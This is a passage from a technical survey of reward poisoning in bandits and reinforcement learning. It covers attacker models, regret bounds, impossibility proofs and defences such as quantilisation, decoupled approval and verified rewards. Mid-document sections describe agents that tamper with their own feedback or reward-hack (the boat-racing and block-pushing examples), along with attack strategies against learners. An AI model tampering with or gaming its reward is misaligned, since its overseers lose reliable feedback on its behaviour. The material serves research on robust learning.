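# Worst-case guarantees for learning agents under reward poisoning

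## What is a reward poisoning attack, and what would a worst-case guarantee promise?

In a reward poisoning attack, someone alters the rewards a learning system observes during training so that it learns behaviour its designers did not want. Any system that learns from rewards can be attacked this way, from recommender systems to agents that learn from human ratings. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) contrasts these attacks with test-time attacks, which feed false observations to a finished policy without changing the policy. A worst-case guarantee is a proved statement about how well the system performs on the true rewards, and it holds for every attack in a stated class, including attacks nobody has tried yet.

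### The learner

The running example is a platform that sells advertising by the click. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) used it in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* to motivate their model of corrupted rewards, which later work adopted. For each page view, the platform picks one ad and receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. It does not know the click rates in advance, so it has to use some page views to try ads that may turn out poor. Suppose a shoe ad draws 6 clicks per 100 views and a hotel ad draws 4. In click fraud, bots posing as visitors run searches that bring up the shoe ad and never click it, until its recorded click rate falls below the hotel ad's and the platform switches. In the model, each ad has a true reward in every round, and the attacker may replace that number before the platform sees it.

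This is a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner chooses one of K actions in each of T rounds and observes a reward for that action only. In the stochastic version every action a has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards with mean $\mu(a)$. The gap $\Delta(a)$ is the distance between that mean and the best mean $\mu^*$, so the hotel ad has a gap of 0.02. Regret adds up the gaps of the actions the learner took:

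$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu(a_t)\right).$$

Showing the hotel ad 10,000 times costs the platform 200 clicks on average.

A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, written o(T), so that its average regret per round goes to zero. Its total regret can still be sizeable. Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, for example, is about a thousand over a million rounds. Clean regret means the regret of a learner when nobody attacks it. An attacker can exploit the no-regret property because the learner learns only from the observed rewards. If the altered rewards make the hotel ad look best throughout, a no-regret learner ends up showing it almost always, which is why an attacker can take over standard learners with so little tampering.

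Showing an ad can also change what happens next. A visitor who sees an irrelevant ad on the first page may leave without viewing any more pages. A Markov decision process (MDP) extends the bandit to include such effects. It has a set of states (say, what the visitor has seen so far), a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state, and a reward for each state-action pair. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses episodes of H steps and defines the value $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ of a policy π as the expected sum of rewards from state s at step h to the end of the episode. Regret over T episodes is the total shortfall in value against the best fixed policy. A bandit is the special case with a single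 state and H = 1.

Banihashem and colleagues use a version without episodes, in which a discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. A policy's occupancy measure $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time it spends taking action a in state s, and its score is

$$\rho^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} \psi^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

Under the formula, if an attacker raises the reward of one pair by 0.5, the policy's apparent score rises by 0.5 times the share of time it spends on that pair. Changes to pairs that the policy rarely visits therefore barely affect its score.

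The platform described so far learns online. It acts, observes and adjusts, and its choices determine which rewards it sees. An offline learner has only a fixed dataset that some earlier policy collected. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) recommends offline learning for healthcare, driving and robotics, where live experiments can be costly or dangerous. Each record in the dataset is a transition (state, action, next state, reward), and the transitions of one episode form a trajectory. An attacker may interfere during data collection, when one change can affect the rest of the trajectory, or may edit single transitions afterwards.

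### Four choices that define the attacker

It is hard to judge a guarantee without knowing which attackers it covers. Attacker models differ in what the attacker can observe, what it can alter, how its effort is measured, and what it is trying to achieve.

The most important difference in what attackers see is whether they know the learner's action before choosing their changes. A weak adversary fixes its changes before the learner draws its action, but it can still know a lot. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, it knows the history, the true rewards of every ad in the current round and the probabilities with which the platform will choose each ad. A strong adversary also sees the draw. Terminology varies between papers. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) uses "medium" for the adversary most others call weak, and reserves the word "attack"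 for the strong one. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) calls the weak adversary "oblivious" and the strong one "targeted".

A strong adversary sees the learner's action before changing the reward. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, trace its advantage over a weak adversary to the way randomised learners estimate rewards. Many of these learners divide each observed reward by the probability with which they chose the action, to make up for actions they seldom try. A platform that shows an ad with probability 0.01 therefore multiplies that ad's recorded reward by 100. A strong adversary can wait until the ad is shown, and then each unit it adds to or subtracts from the reward moves the estimate by 100. A weak adversary must choose its change beforehand, so the change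 counts only with probability 0.01 and moves the estimate by 100 × 0.01 = 1 on average. Randomising therefore protects the learner only against an attacker that cannot see which action was chosen. A learner that never randomises loses this protection, since a weak adversary can compute its next action in advance.

A white-box attacker knows the environment's rewards and transitions, while a black-box attacker has to estimate them by watching. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves its theorems for the white-box case and supports the black-box case mainly by experiment. The white-box assumption is the safe one for a defender, because a bound that holds against an attacker who knows the rewards and transitions also holds against one who has to estimate them.

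Researchers usually distinguish between attacks with bounded and unbounded rewards. In a bounded attack, the altered reward must stay in the range of genuine ones, for example between 0 and 1. Click fraud is bounded because a bot can only fake a click or withhold one. An intruder with access to the platform's revenue log could mount an unbounded attack, for example by entering minus 500. Rangi and colleagues found that the effect of an attack depends crucially on whether rewards are bounded, and that a bound can make some targets impossible for the attacker to achieve. *CRIMED* (2023) considers corruption that has no size limit but occurs at random, motivated partly by contaminated financial data.

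An attacker's effort can be measured in several ways, and the choice affects what a theorem means. Attack cost is the sum of the changes to the rewards of the actions the learner takes. The corruption level C is the sum, over rounds, of the largest change to any action's reward in that round. Another measure is the number of corrupted rounds. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this count is never smaller than either sum, since no single change exceeds 1. Other models fix the share of rounds that are corrupted. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) discusses one in which the attacker corrupts each round independently with some probability η. A fixed share is a much harsher assumption over a long run. If C stays at 1,000 while the number of rounds T grows, the average corruption per round shrinks towards zero, whereas a share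 of 1 per cent means that the number of corrupted rounds grows in proportion to T. For a fixed dataset, the natural unit is the number of trajectories or transitions added, deleted or altered.

The last choice is the attacker's aim. The hotel chain wants the platform to show its ad, so its attack has a target policy. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment attackable for a given target if, against any no-regret learner, some attack with total cost o(T) makes the learner follow the target in all but o(T) of the T episodes. A vandal wants the platform to lose as much as possible, whichever ad it shows. Wang and colleagues consider this kind of adversary, which maximises regret. Protection against one aim does not guarantee protection against the other. Even if no low-cost attack can promote the hotel ad, a low-cost attack may still push the platform towards some third ad that is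 worse than both.

### Attack cost and C on the same run

Suppose the attacker erases every click on the shoe ad during three page views. The platform shows the hotel ad, the shoe ad, and then the hotel ad again.

| Round | Shoe ad: true → altered | Hotel ad: true → altered | Ad shown | Change to the ad shown | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | Hotel | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Shoe | 1 | 1 |
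| 3 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Hotel | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | | Attack cost = 1 | C = 3 |

In two of the three rounds, the attacker changed a reward the learner never saw. C counts those changes but attack cost does not, so attack cost can never exceed C.

Over a long run, an attacker who sees the learner's action before altering rewards can need far less corruption than one who doesn't. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who pushes the best action's reward below the second-best action's mean whenever the learner tries the best action. If the attacker sees the action first, it alters rewards only in those rounds, and against some learners the total corruption grows no faster than log T. Otherwise, it has to alter the best action's reward in all T rounds to be sure of the same effect.

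Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that choosing a measure of corruption and choosing an adversary are two views of the same thing. A strong adversary could plan a change for each ad before the draw, then make only the change planned for the ad that comes up. Attack cost is the sum of the sizes of the changes it makes. A weak adversary has to set a limit on its change that applies whichever ad comes up, and C is the sum of those limits. A guarantee in terms of attack cost therefore holds against strong adversaries, while one in terms of C holds against weak adversaries.

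Published bounds use the letter C for different quantities, so two bounds that look identical can differ by as much as the two totals in the table, or far more. C is the attack cost in Di and Gu and in Wang and colleagues, but it is the corruption level in Lykouris and colleagues and in Gupta and colleagues. Wang and colleagues write the corruption level as C′, and Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues write it as C∞.

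### Regret on true rewards and on observed rewards

Computing regret from the individual rewards instead of the means gives two different values for the same three rounds. On the true rewards, always showing the shoe ad would have earned 3 and the platform earned 2, so its regret is 1. On the altered rewards, the best fixed choice is the hotel ad, with a total of 1. The platform's observed total is also 1, so its regret according to its own records is 0.

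Regret should be measured on observed rewards if the corruption changes the outcomes themselves, and on true rewards if it changes only what the learner sees. Lykouris and colleagues use observed rewards because the learner in their model receives the altered number as its actual payoff. Gupta and colleagues use the true means and argue that click fraud calls for this, because a platform has no interest in doing well on fake clicks. Ito leaves the decision to the application. The right choice could differ even for the same platform, depending on whether it keeps the money from fraudulent clicks or has to refund it.

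Fortunately the two values cannot drift arbitrarily far apart. Take any fixed ad. Its total observed reward differs from its total true reward by at most C, because in no round did its reward change by more than that round's largest change. The total of the ads the platform actually showed differs by at most the attack cost, which is itself at most C. Regret is the best fixed total minus the platform's total, hence

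$$|R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{observed}}| \le C + \text{attack cost} \le 2C.$$

In the table the difference is 1 and the limit is 6.

If a bound already contains a term proportional to C, adding 2C changes only the constant, so the bound has the same order for observed and true rewards. But a bound that grows more slowly with C becomes weaker when converted from observed to true rewards. Ito proved an observed regret bound of order $\log N/\Delta + \sqrt{C\log N/\Delta}$ for prediction with expert advice, where the learner sees the outcome of all N options after each round. The version for true rewards is of order $\log N/\Delta + C$. If $\log N/\Delta = 100$ and C = 10,000, then, ignoring constants, the bound is about 1,100 for observed rewards and 10,100 for true rewards.

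Exp3, a bandit algorithm for rewards that an adversary may choose freely, is a more extreme case. Its observed regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ however much corruption there is, but the conversion bounds its regret on true rewards only by $\sqrt{T} + 2C$, which is vacuous once C is a sizeable fraction of T. Gupta and colleagues construct a hard instance on which Exp3 loses an amount proportional to T on the uncorrupted rounds and offsets it with gains on the corrupted ones, but those gains are worthless to an advertiser.

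### What a guarantee can state

No learner can guarantee anything against unrestricted corruption, so every useful theorem assumes some restriction on the attacker and gives a guarantee that holds under it. These guarantees come in four forms.

Most results for bandits are regret bounds that grow with C. Gupta and colleagues prove that the true regret of their algorithm BARBAR is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

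$$KC + \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\,\log\!\left(\frac{K}{\delta}\log T\right),$$

where the sum runs over all actions except the best one, $i^*$. With C = 0 this is close to the best possible clean regret. With ten ads and C = 1,000 the corruption term is of the order of 10,000 clicks. That would be 1 per cent of a million page views, and half of everything over 20,000. The algorithm does not need to know C in advance, which is a considerable convenience. But the bound is only as reassuring as C is small, and how much fraud there will be is a question about the world that no theorem answers.

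A floor on true return guarantees that a policy earns at least a certain amount on the true rewards, without comparing it with the best policy. Banihashem and colleagues compute a defended policy from poisoned rewards alone and prove that its true score is at least as high as its score on the poisoned rewards, which the defender can calculate. They don't limit the size of the attack, but the floor depends on their assumption that the attacker made the smallest change that makes its target policy optimal by a set margin.

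Another kind of guarantee is a lower bound on the attack cost. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that in some environments, forcing a given target policy requires an attack cost proportional to T, even when the learner is LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm without defences. They call this intrinsic robustness, meaning that no attack whose cost grows more slowly than T can force that target on every no-regret learner. Such an attack may still force a different target in the same environment, or force the same target on a particular no-regret learner. The result also doesn't bound the learner's true reward against an attacker who can sustain a cost proportional to T.

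A certificate gives a numerical guarantee for one trained policy. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, introduced certificates for offline learning that give the number of poisoned trajectories the training can tolerate. Liu, Cullen and colleagues distinguish two levels. An action-level certificate guarantees that training on any dataset within r changes of the clean one leads to the same action in a given state. A policy-level certificate guarantees that the expected total reward stays above a computed floor. Both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. They object that the older theory measures the distance to an optimal policy nobody can attain in practice, and does so only in orders of growth, which tells a practitioner little about the policy at hand. The objection is fair, but an action-level certificate guarantees only that an action is stable, not that it is good. A policy that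 shows the hotel ad whatever the data contain would get a perfect certificate and still lose 200 clicks in every 10,000 page views.

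## Is any guarantee possible without assumptions about the corruption?

No guarantee is possible if any true reward can turn into any observed one, because the observed rewards then carry no information about the true ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this for every policy an agent could follow. They also proved that standard agents can fail almost completely when only two states are corrupt, and looked for the weakest extra assumptions that would make a guarantee possible.

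Their model, the corrupt reward MDP, is an ordinary MDP with one addition. Each of its finitely many states s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $F_s$ turns that into the reward the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = F_s(R(s)).$$

In a clean state $F_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in the shower $F_s$ turns every true reward into 1. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it doesn't know R or F. It knows only a class of environments that includes the real one. Its regret is the true reward it loses compared with a policy chosen with knowledge of the environment, and its worst-case regret is the largest regret it can have in any environment in the class.

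The corruption need not come from an attacker. In 2016 Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. The model also sets no limit on total corruption. Corruption depends on the state, so an agent that stays in a corrupt state receives the same false reward at every step, and the corruption level C grows in proportion to time. Regret bounds that grow with C give no guarantee in that case.

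### The mirror-image proof

Everitt and colleagues proved a no-free-lunch theorem for the case where the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, with rewards on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1. In this case, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

For the proof, take any environment μ with true rewards R and corruption function F. Its mirror image μ⁻ has the same states, actions and transitions, but its true rewards are $R^-(s) = 1 - R(s)$ and its corruption function is $F^-_s(x) = F_s(1-x)$. Both environments belong to the class, since the class contains everything. The observed rewards are identical in the two:

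$$F^-_s(R^-(s)) = F_s\big(1-(1-R(s))\big) = F_s(R(s)).$$

A policy can respond only to what the agent observes, so it behaves in the same way in μ and in μ⁻. Write $G(\mu,\pi)$ for the expected total true reward of policy π over t steps. The true rewards of any state in the two environments add up to 1, hence

$$G(\mu,\pi) + G(\mu^-,\pi) = t.$$

Let M be the highest total that any policy can earn in μ, and m the lowest. Whichever policy earns least in μ earns most in the mirror image, so the highest total in μ⁻ is t − m. Adding the regret of π in the two environments gives

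$$\big(M - G(\mu,\pi)\big) + \big(t - m - G(\mu^-,\pi)\big) = M - m.$$

At least one of the two regrets must therefore be (M − m)/2 or more. The largest regret any policy can have in μ is M − m. Choosing the μ that maximizes this difference completes the proof.

Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy in μ earns 90 and the worst earns 10. A policy that earns 90 in μ earns 10 in the mirror image, where the best total is also 90. Its regret is 0 in μ and 80 in the mirror image. A policy that earns 50 in both has a regret of 40 in each, and no policy has a worst-case regret below 40.

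Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, turns the proof into a game with two buttons. One button gives a point, the other gives nothing, and a scorekeeper reports each result. After four rounds the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped rewards or the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of every result, and both explanations predict the same reports forever.

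What defeats the agent is that it doesn't know how the true and observed rewards are related. The sheer amount of corruption matters less. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) builds on a 2020 method by Wang and co-authors for rewards with random errors. Their method uses a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities with which each true reward appears as each observed one. For clicks it needs only two numbers, the probability a that a non-click appears as a click and the probability b that a click goes missing. The average observed reward is then

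$$a + (1 - a - b) \times \text{true average},$$

which the learner can solve for the true average. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, an ad with a true click rate of 0.06 shows a rate of 0.136, and (0.136 − 0.1)/0.6 gives 0.06 again. Even a channel that reverses every record (a = b = 1) does no harm to a learner that knows it, because the learner can read the records backwards. The method breaks down when a + b = 1, since the observed average is then a for every ad. Stable, measurable error rates are a fair assumption for a sensor or an automatic grader. They are a poor one for an attacker, who can fake clicks on one ad and suppress them on another.

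### Two corrupt states can be enough

The mirror image of a clean environment has false rewards in almost every state, so it seems natural to assume that most states are clean. Everitt and colleagues divided the states into safe ones, where observed rewards are always true, and n risky ones, of which at most q are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that observed rewards stay close to true ones, but rejected this because it fails in all their examples. In the shower example, the true reward may be zero while the observed reward is the maximum.

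The environment is also designed to be easy for the agent. The agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and high rewards are common. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of at least 1/2.

They then examined two agents. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises the observed reward it expects. A Bayesian agent assigns a prior probability to every environment in the class, including those with corruption, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximises the true reward it expects. One would hope that the Bayesian agent does better. Yet for both agents there are classes of easy environments in which the worst-case regret per step approaches

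$$1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

With 100 risky states that is 0.99, when the maximum conceivable loss is 1.

The proof needs only two corrupt states. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, and the possible rewards run in even steps from 1/n to 1. Once the agent has explored everything, it calculates that one state, $s^*$, is best and stays there. Another state, s′, has the lowest observed reward, 1/n. The observed rewards would be exactly the same in an environment where the true reward of $s^*$ is 1/n and that of s′ is 1. In that environment, the agent still settles in $s^*$ and earns 1/n per step, although it could earn 1 in s′.

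Allowing for corruption doesn't protect the Bayesian agent, because it has no data to identify which states are corrupt. Its prior might lead it to distrust the maximum reward and choose a state with an observed reward of 0.8 instead, but the same swap then works on that state. The argument fails only if the prior is so even that the agent never prefers one state to another.

The theorem is about the worst environment in the class. When the corruption comes from sensor faults, a designer may reasonably consider such an unlucky swap improbable. But an attacker who can predict where the agent will settle can choose those two states on purpose. To prevent this, a designer can give the agent data that would expose the false rewards, or make its final choice unpredictable.

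### Feedback about a state from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower inflates the robot's readings, readings it receives in the kitchen cannot reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state s receives a reading about a randomly drawn state. They assume that at most q states are corrupt and that all readings the agent receives in the other states are accurate, whichever state they are about.

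The example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. An ordinary agent observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. An agent with decoupled feedback receives readings about both states whichever state it is in, and the readings are always 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. The table lists which states would have to be corrupt for each combination of true rewards.

| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Ordinary feedback | Decoupled feedback |
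|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | None | None |
| 0 and 0 | State 2 | Both |
| 1 and 1 | State 1 | Both |
| 1 and 0 | Both | Both |

Since at most one state is corrupt, the ordinary agent can rule out only the last row. The agent with decoupled feedback can rule out every row but the first, so it knows the true rewards.

This works because the two sets of readings agree. If they had differed, the agent would have known that one of its two states was corrupt but not which. To be sure of finding the true reward whatever the readings are, the agent needs to observe each state either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. Among 2q + 1 observers, at most q can be wrong, so a majority of at least q + 1 report the true reward. With only 2q observers, q corrupt ones could all give the same false reading and force a tie.

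Everitt and colleagues proved that under this condition an agent can learn all true rewards in a finite expected time, provided it can reach every state. The Bayesian agent that failed so badly with ordinary feedback now has an average regret that tends to zero. Their bound on the learning time is enormous, though. With S states, A actions and at most D expected steps between any two states, it is

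$$4\,D\,A^{2D}\,S^3,$$

which for 100 states, four actions and D = 5 comes to about 21 trillion steps. It comes from an agent that wanders at random, and a sensible exploration strategy should need far fewer. But the theorem itself doesn't promise a fast recovery.

The condition is most plausible when a person occasionally gives the agent careful evaluations of situations in a laboratory secured by the designers. Everitt and colleagues also regard learning values from stories as promising, because an agent can hear a story about almost any situation wherever it happens to be. They are less confident about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the rewards from what a human does, because a human's choice reveals something only about states a few steps away. They construct a case in which all evidence about the human's preference between two states comes from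 one of them, where the agent misreads the human's actions. The agent therefore settles in the wrong state and suffers the maximum regret.

It matters a lot that the errors come from the agent's surroundings. If the person who evaluates the situations is biased, every reading contains the same bias, so adding observers doesn't help. The impossibility result then applies again, because the agent can't distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in the same way.

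### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

An agent can also corrupt its own feedback, for example by pressing a button that raises its score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) adapts decoupled feedback to this problem. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one and asks a supervisor how good the other would be, then learns only from that answer.

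Suppose an agent chooses equally often between working, which deserves a score of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score. An ordinary agent observes 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. If the agent instead independently draws one action to take and one to ask about, half of the scores for each action it asks about include the extra 10. Scores for working then average 6 and scores for tampering average 5, which preserves the correct difference of 1.

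The general proof for their policy-gradient algorithm follows the same idea. Let k be the action in the question, d(k) its deserved score, and c the amount that tampering adds. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to the observed score times the gradient of log π(k). Because c doesn't depend on k, the expected change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d(k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[d(k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)\big].$$

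The last factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. The policy therefore changes, on average, exactly as it would without tampering.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an agent can tamper with it by pushing them. A standard agent tampered in 78 per cent of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. The policy-gradient version of their method tampered in 6 per cent and earned 13.7, and the Q-learning version tampered in 12 per cent and earned 11.9. An agent with secure access to the true rewards also moved the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes and earned 14.8.

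Most of the improvement came from the kind of approval the agents learned from, rather than from the independent draws. Agents that learned from the same kind of approval, but asked about the action they were taking, tampered in 18 and 26 per cent of episodes. The approval scores already account for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead for chances to tamper. Uesato and colleagues computed the scores with a network they had trained on the true rewards, and a human supervisor would be less accurate.

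They concede that their assumption about tampering is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails whenever an action raises the score only for questions about that same action, which is the effect an attacker with a target policy would want. The hotel chain, for instance, would inflate the scores for its own ad and leave the others alone. The method defends against the agent's own tampering but gives no guarantee against the hotel chain.

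### Choosing at random among good-enough states

Extra feedback is not always available. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, uses only the observed rewards. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

Assume again that the environment is easy, and that there are n states, none of them known to be safe. High rewards are common, so at least (1 − δ)n states pass the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case these are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

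$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)n}\right).$$

Corruption could also push good states below the threshold, but every state it hides in this way uses up one of the q, so the bound still holds. A higher threshold raises the value of the clean states in the pool but shrinks the pool, which makes a corrupt pick more likely. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/n}$, and the average regret per step is then at most

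$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/n}\right)^2.$$

If 1 state in 100 is corrupt, the square root of that fraction is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. At least ten states pass the threshold, and at most one of them is corrupt. The agent therefore earns at least 0.9 with probability at least 0.9, which averages to at least 0.81, so its regret is at most 0.19. With two corrupt states, the regret bound is about 0.26, whereas the ordinary and Bayesian agents can have a regret of 0.99. If a quarter of all states are corrupt, the bound rises to 0.75 and is of little use.

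These figures are averages over the random pick. An agent that picks the corrupt state stays there and may earn nothing forever. The guarantee also depends on the corruption being in place before the agent picks. An attacker who could corrupt the chosen state after the pick would defeat it, much as a strong adversary defeats a randomised bandit learner.

Adding randomness to the agent's actions isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and all the rest lead to a corrupt state that shows a slightly higher reward. An agent that sometimes acts at random still ends up in the corrupt state most of the time, because most actions lead there. A quantiliser picks at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of reaching the good one.

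The agents ran on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the rest were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. For comparison, the last row gives the average true reward from picking uniformly at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
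|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even draw (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilisers did far better with two or four goal tiles, though their results varied widely between runs, as expected when a single pick determines the result. With one goal tile, the three quantilisers should by definition draw from the same two tiles and earn about 0.45, because all three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Two of them earned much less, which suggests that the agent in the experiment differed from the agent in the theorem. The grid also breaks the theorem's assumption that high rewards are common,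 so the experiment illustrates the idea more than it tests the bound.

In most real tasks an agent can't collect a high reward by standing still. For these tasks, Everitt and colleagues define a quantiliser that picks among whole policies. It assigns each policy its own group of states, with no overlap between groups, and every state in a group must contribute a minimum share of that policy's reward. It then picks a policy with probability proportional to the size of its group. Simply picking at random from all policies with a high observed reward would not work, because thousands of them might get that reward from the same corrupt state. The quantiliser's bound has the same form as before, but it is weak because travel between rewarding states forces δ towards zero. The agent would also have to evaluate every possible policy first, and Everitt and colleagues describe it as unsuitable for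 practical use.

Quantilisation is one of several proposals to optimise an imperfect reward less hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related theorem. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy for the true reward causes a catastrophe unless its designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. But however little the designers can communicate about the true reward, some proxy would let a sufficiently constrained agent improve on current performance, though the theorem gives no method for finding it.

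A common way to constrain an agent is to penalise it for differing from a base policy, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this penalty can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. Bounded rewards, such as clicks, prevent this failure.

### Verified rewards

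A learner can also avoid the impossibility result if it can sometimes see a true reward. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, studied bandits in which the learner can verify the reward in any round through an audit or a secure channel. The attacker, a strong adversary, can change every unverified reward to any value between 0 and 1.

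Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, explores first and then commits. It verifies every reward while it explores, and stops when it has identified the best action with probability at least 1 − 1/T. From then on it takes that action in every round and ignores all further rewards, so the attacker has nothing left to influence. Its expected regret and its expected number of verified rewards are of order

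$$\sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

Verifying on the order of log T rewards therefore restores regret of order log T, which is the best possible order even without an attack. Rangi and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve this regret if the number of verified rewards grows more slowly than log T. A second algorithm, Secure-UCB, achieves the same orders of regret and verification but mixes exploration with exploitation throughout.

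The number of verified page views needed depends heavily on the gap. For the shoe and hotel ads, with a gap of 0.02, the formula gives about 34,500 verified page views out of a million (3.5 per cent), ignoring constants, and about 40,300 out of ten million (0.4 per cent). With a gap of 0.2, a few hundred would be enough.

A fixed limit on the number of verifications leads to a less cheerful result. If the learner can verify at most N rewards and the attacker has no limit, then for every algorithm there is a bandit with K actions on which its regret is at least of order

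$$T\sqrt{K/N}.$$

This is consistent with the log T result, which holds for a fixed gap as T grows. The lower bound lets the gap depend on N, and the hardest gap is just too small to detect from N verified rewards. If each verification counts as much as one lost click, the sum of regret and verifications is at least of order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case, or about 10,000 for a million page views. A learner can do better if total corruption is also limited. Against a weak adversary, a third algorithm has regret at most the smaller of C and $T/\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithms and factors of K. For a strong adversary, Rangi and colleagues could match this bound only if the learner knows C in advance.

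Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, extends the idea to a team of agents that face the same bandit. If an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of everything the team observes, no-regret learning is impossible without clean data. It becomes possible again with roughly $K\log(\cdot)/\Delta^2$ verified rewards, where Δ is now the smallest gap, and the team's regret then no longer depends on the amount of corruption. The size of the team enters only through the logarithm, so ten agents need hardly more verified rewards than one. For this to work, each agent recommends an action with a confidence interval computed from verified rewards alone, and the others ignore recommendations without a good interval. If the agents share all their raw observations instead, one false reward enters every agent's estimates, and the damage can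 grow in proportion to the size of the team.

Of the assumptions that restore a guarantee, access to some verified rewards is probably the easiest to satisfy deliberately, because a company can pay for audits but can't decide how many of its states are corrupt. The audit has to measure the true reward, though. The ad platform could show its ads to a panel of people it knows to be human, whose clicks would be free of fraud, but paid panellists may not click like ordinary visitors. Secure-ETC also assumes that click rates never change, so after committing to the shoe ad, it would keep showing it even if everyone stopped buying shoes.

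A learner also has to use the verified data correctly, which a fixed algorithm does by construction and a language model may not. Nik Khah gave three language models the reports from the two-button game and one verified result. That result is enough to tell whether the scorekeeper is lying, because the rules state that a scorekeeper who starts to lie lies in every later round. Qwen2.5-72B recognised every lying scorekeeper, but when nothing had changed and the scorekeeper was honest, it still called the scorekeeper a liar 38 per cent of the time. It could understand the prompts for this case, since it answered all of them correctly when they stated outright what had happened. The error rate may not carry over to current systems, because the models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning in writing, and all three are well behind today's best.

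## How cheaply can an attacker take over a standard learner?

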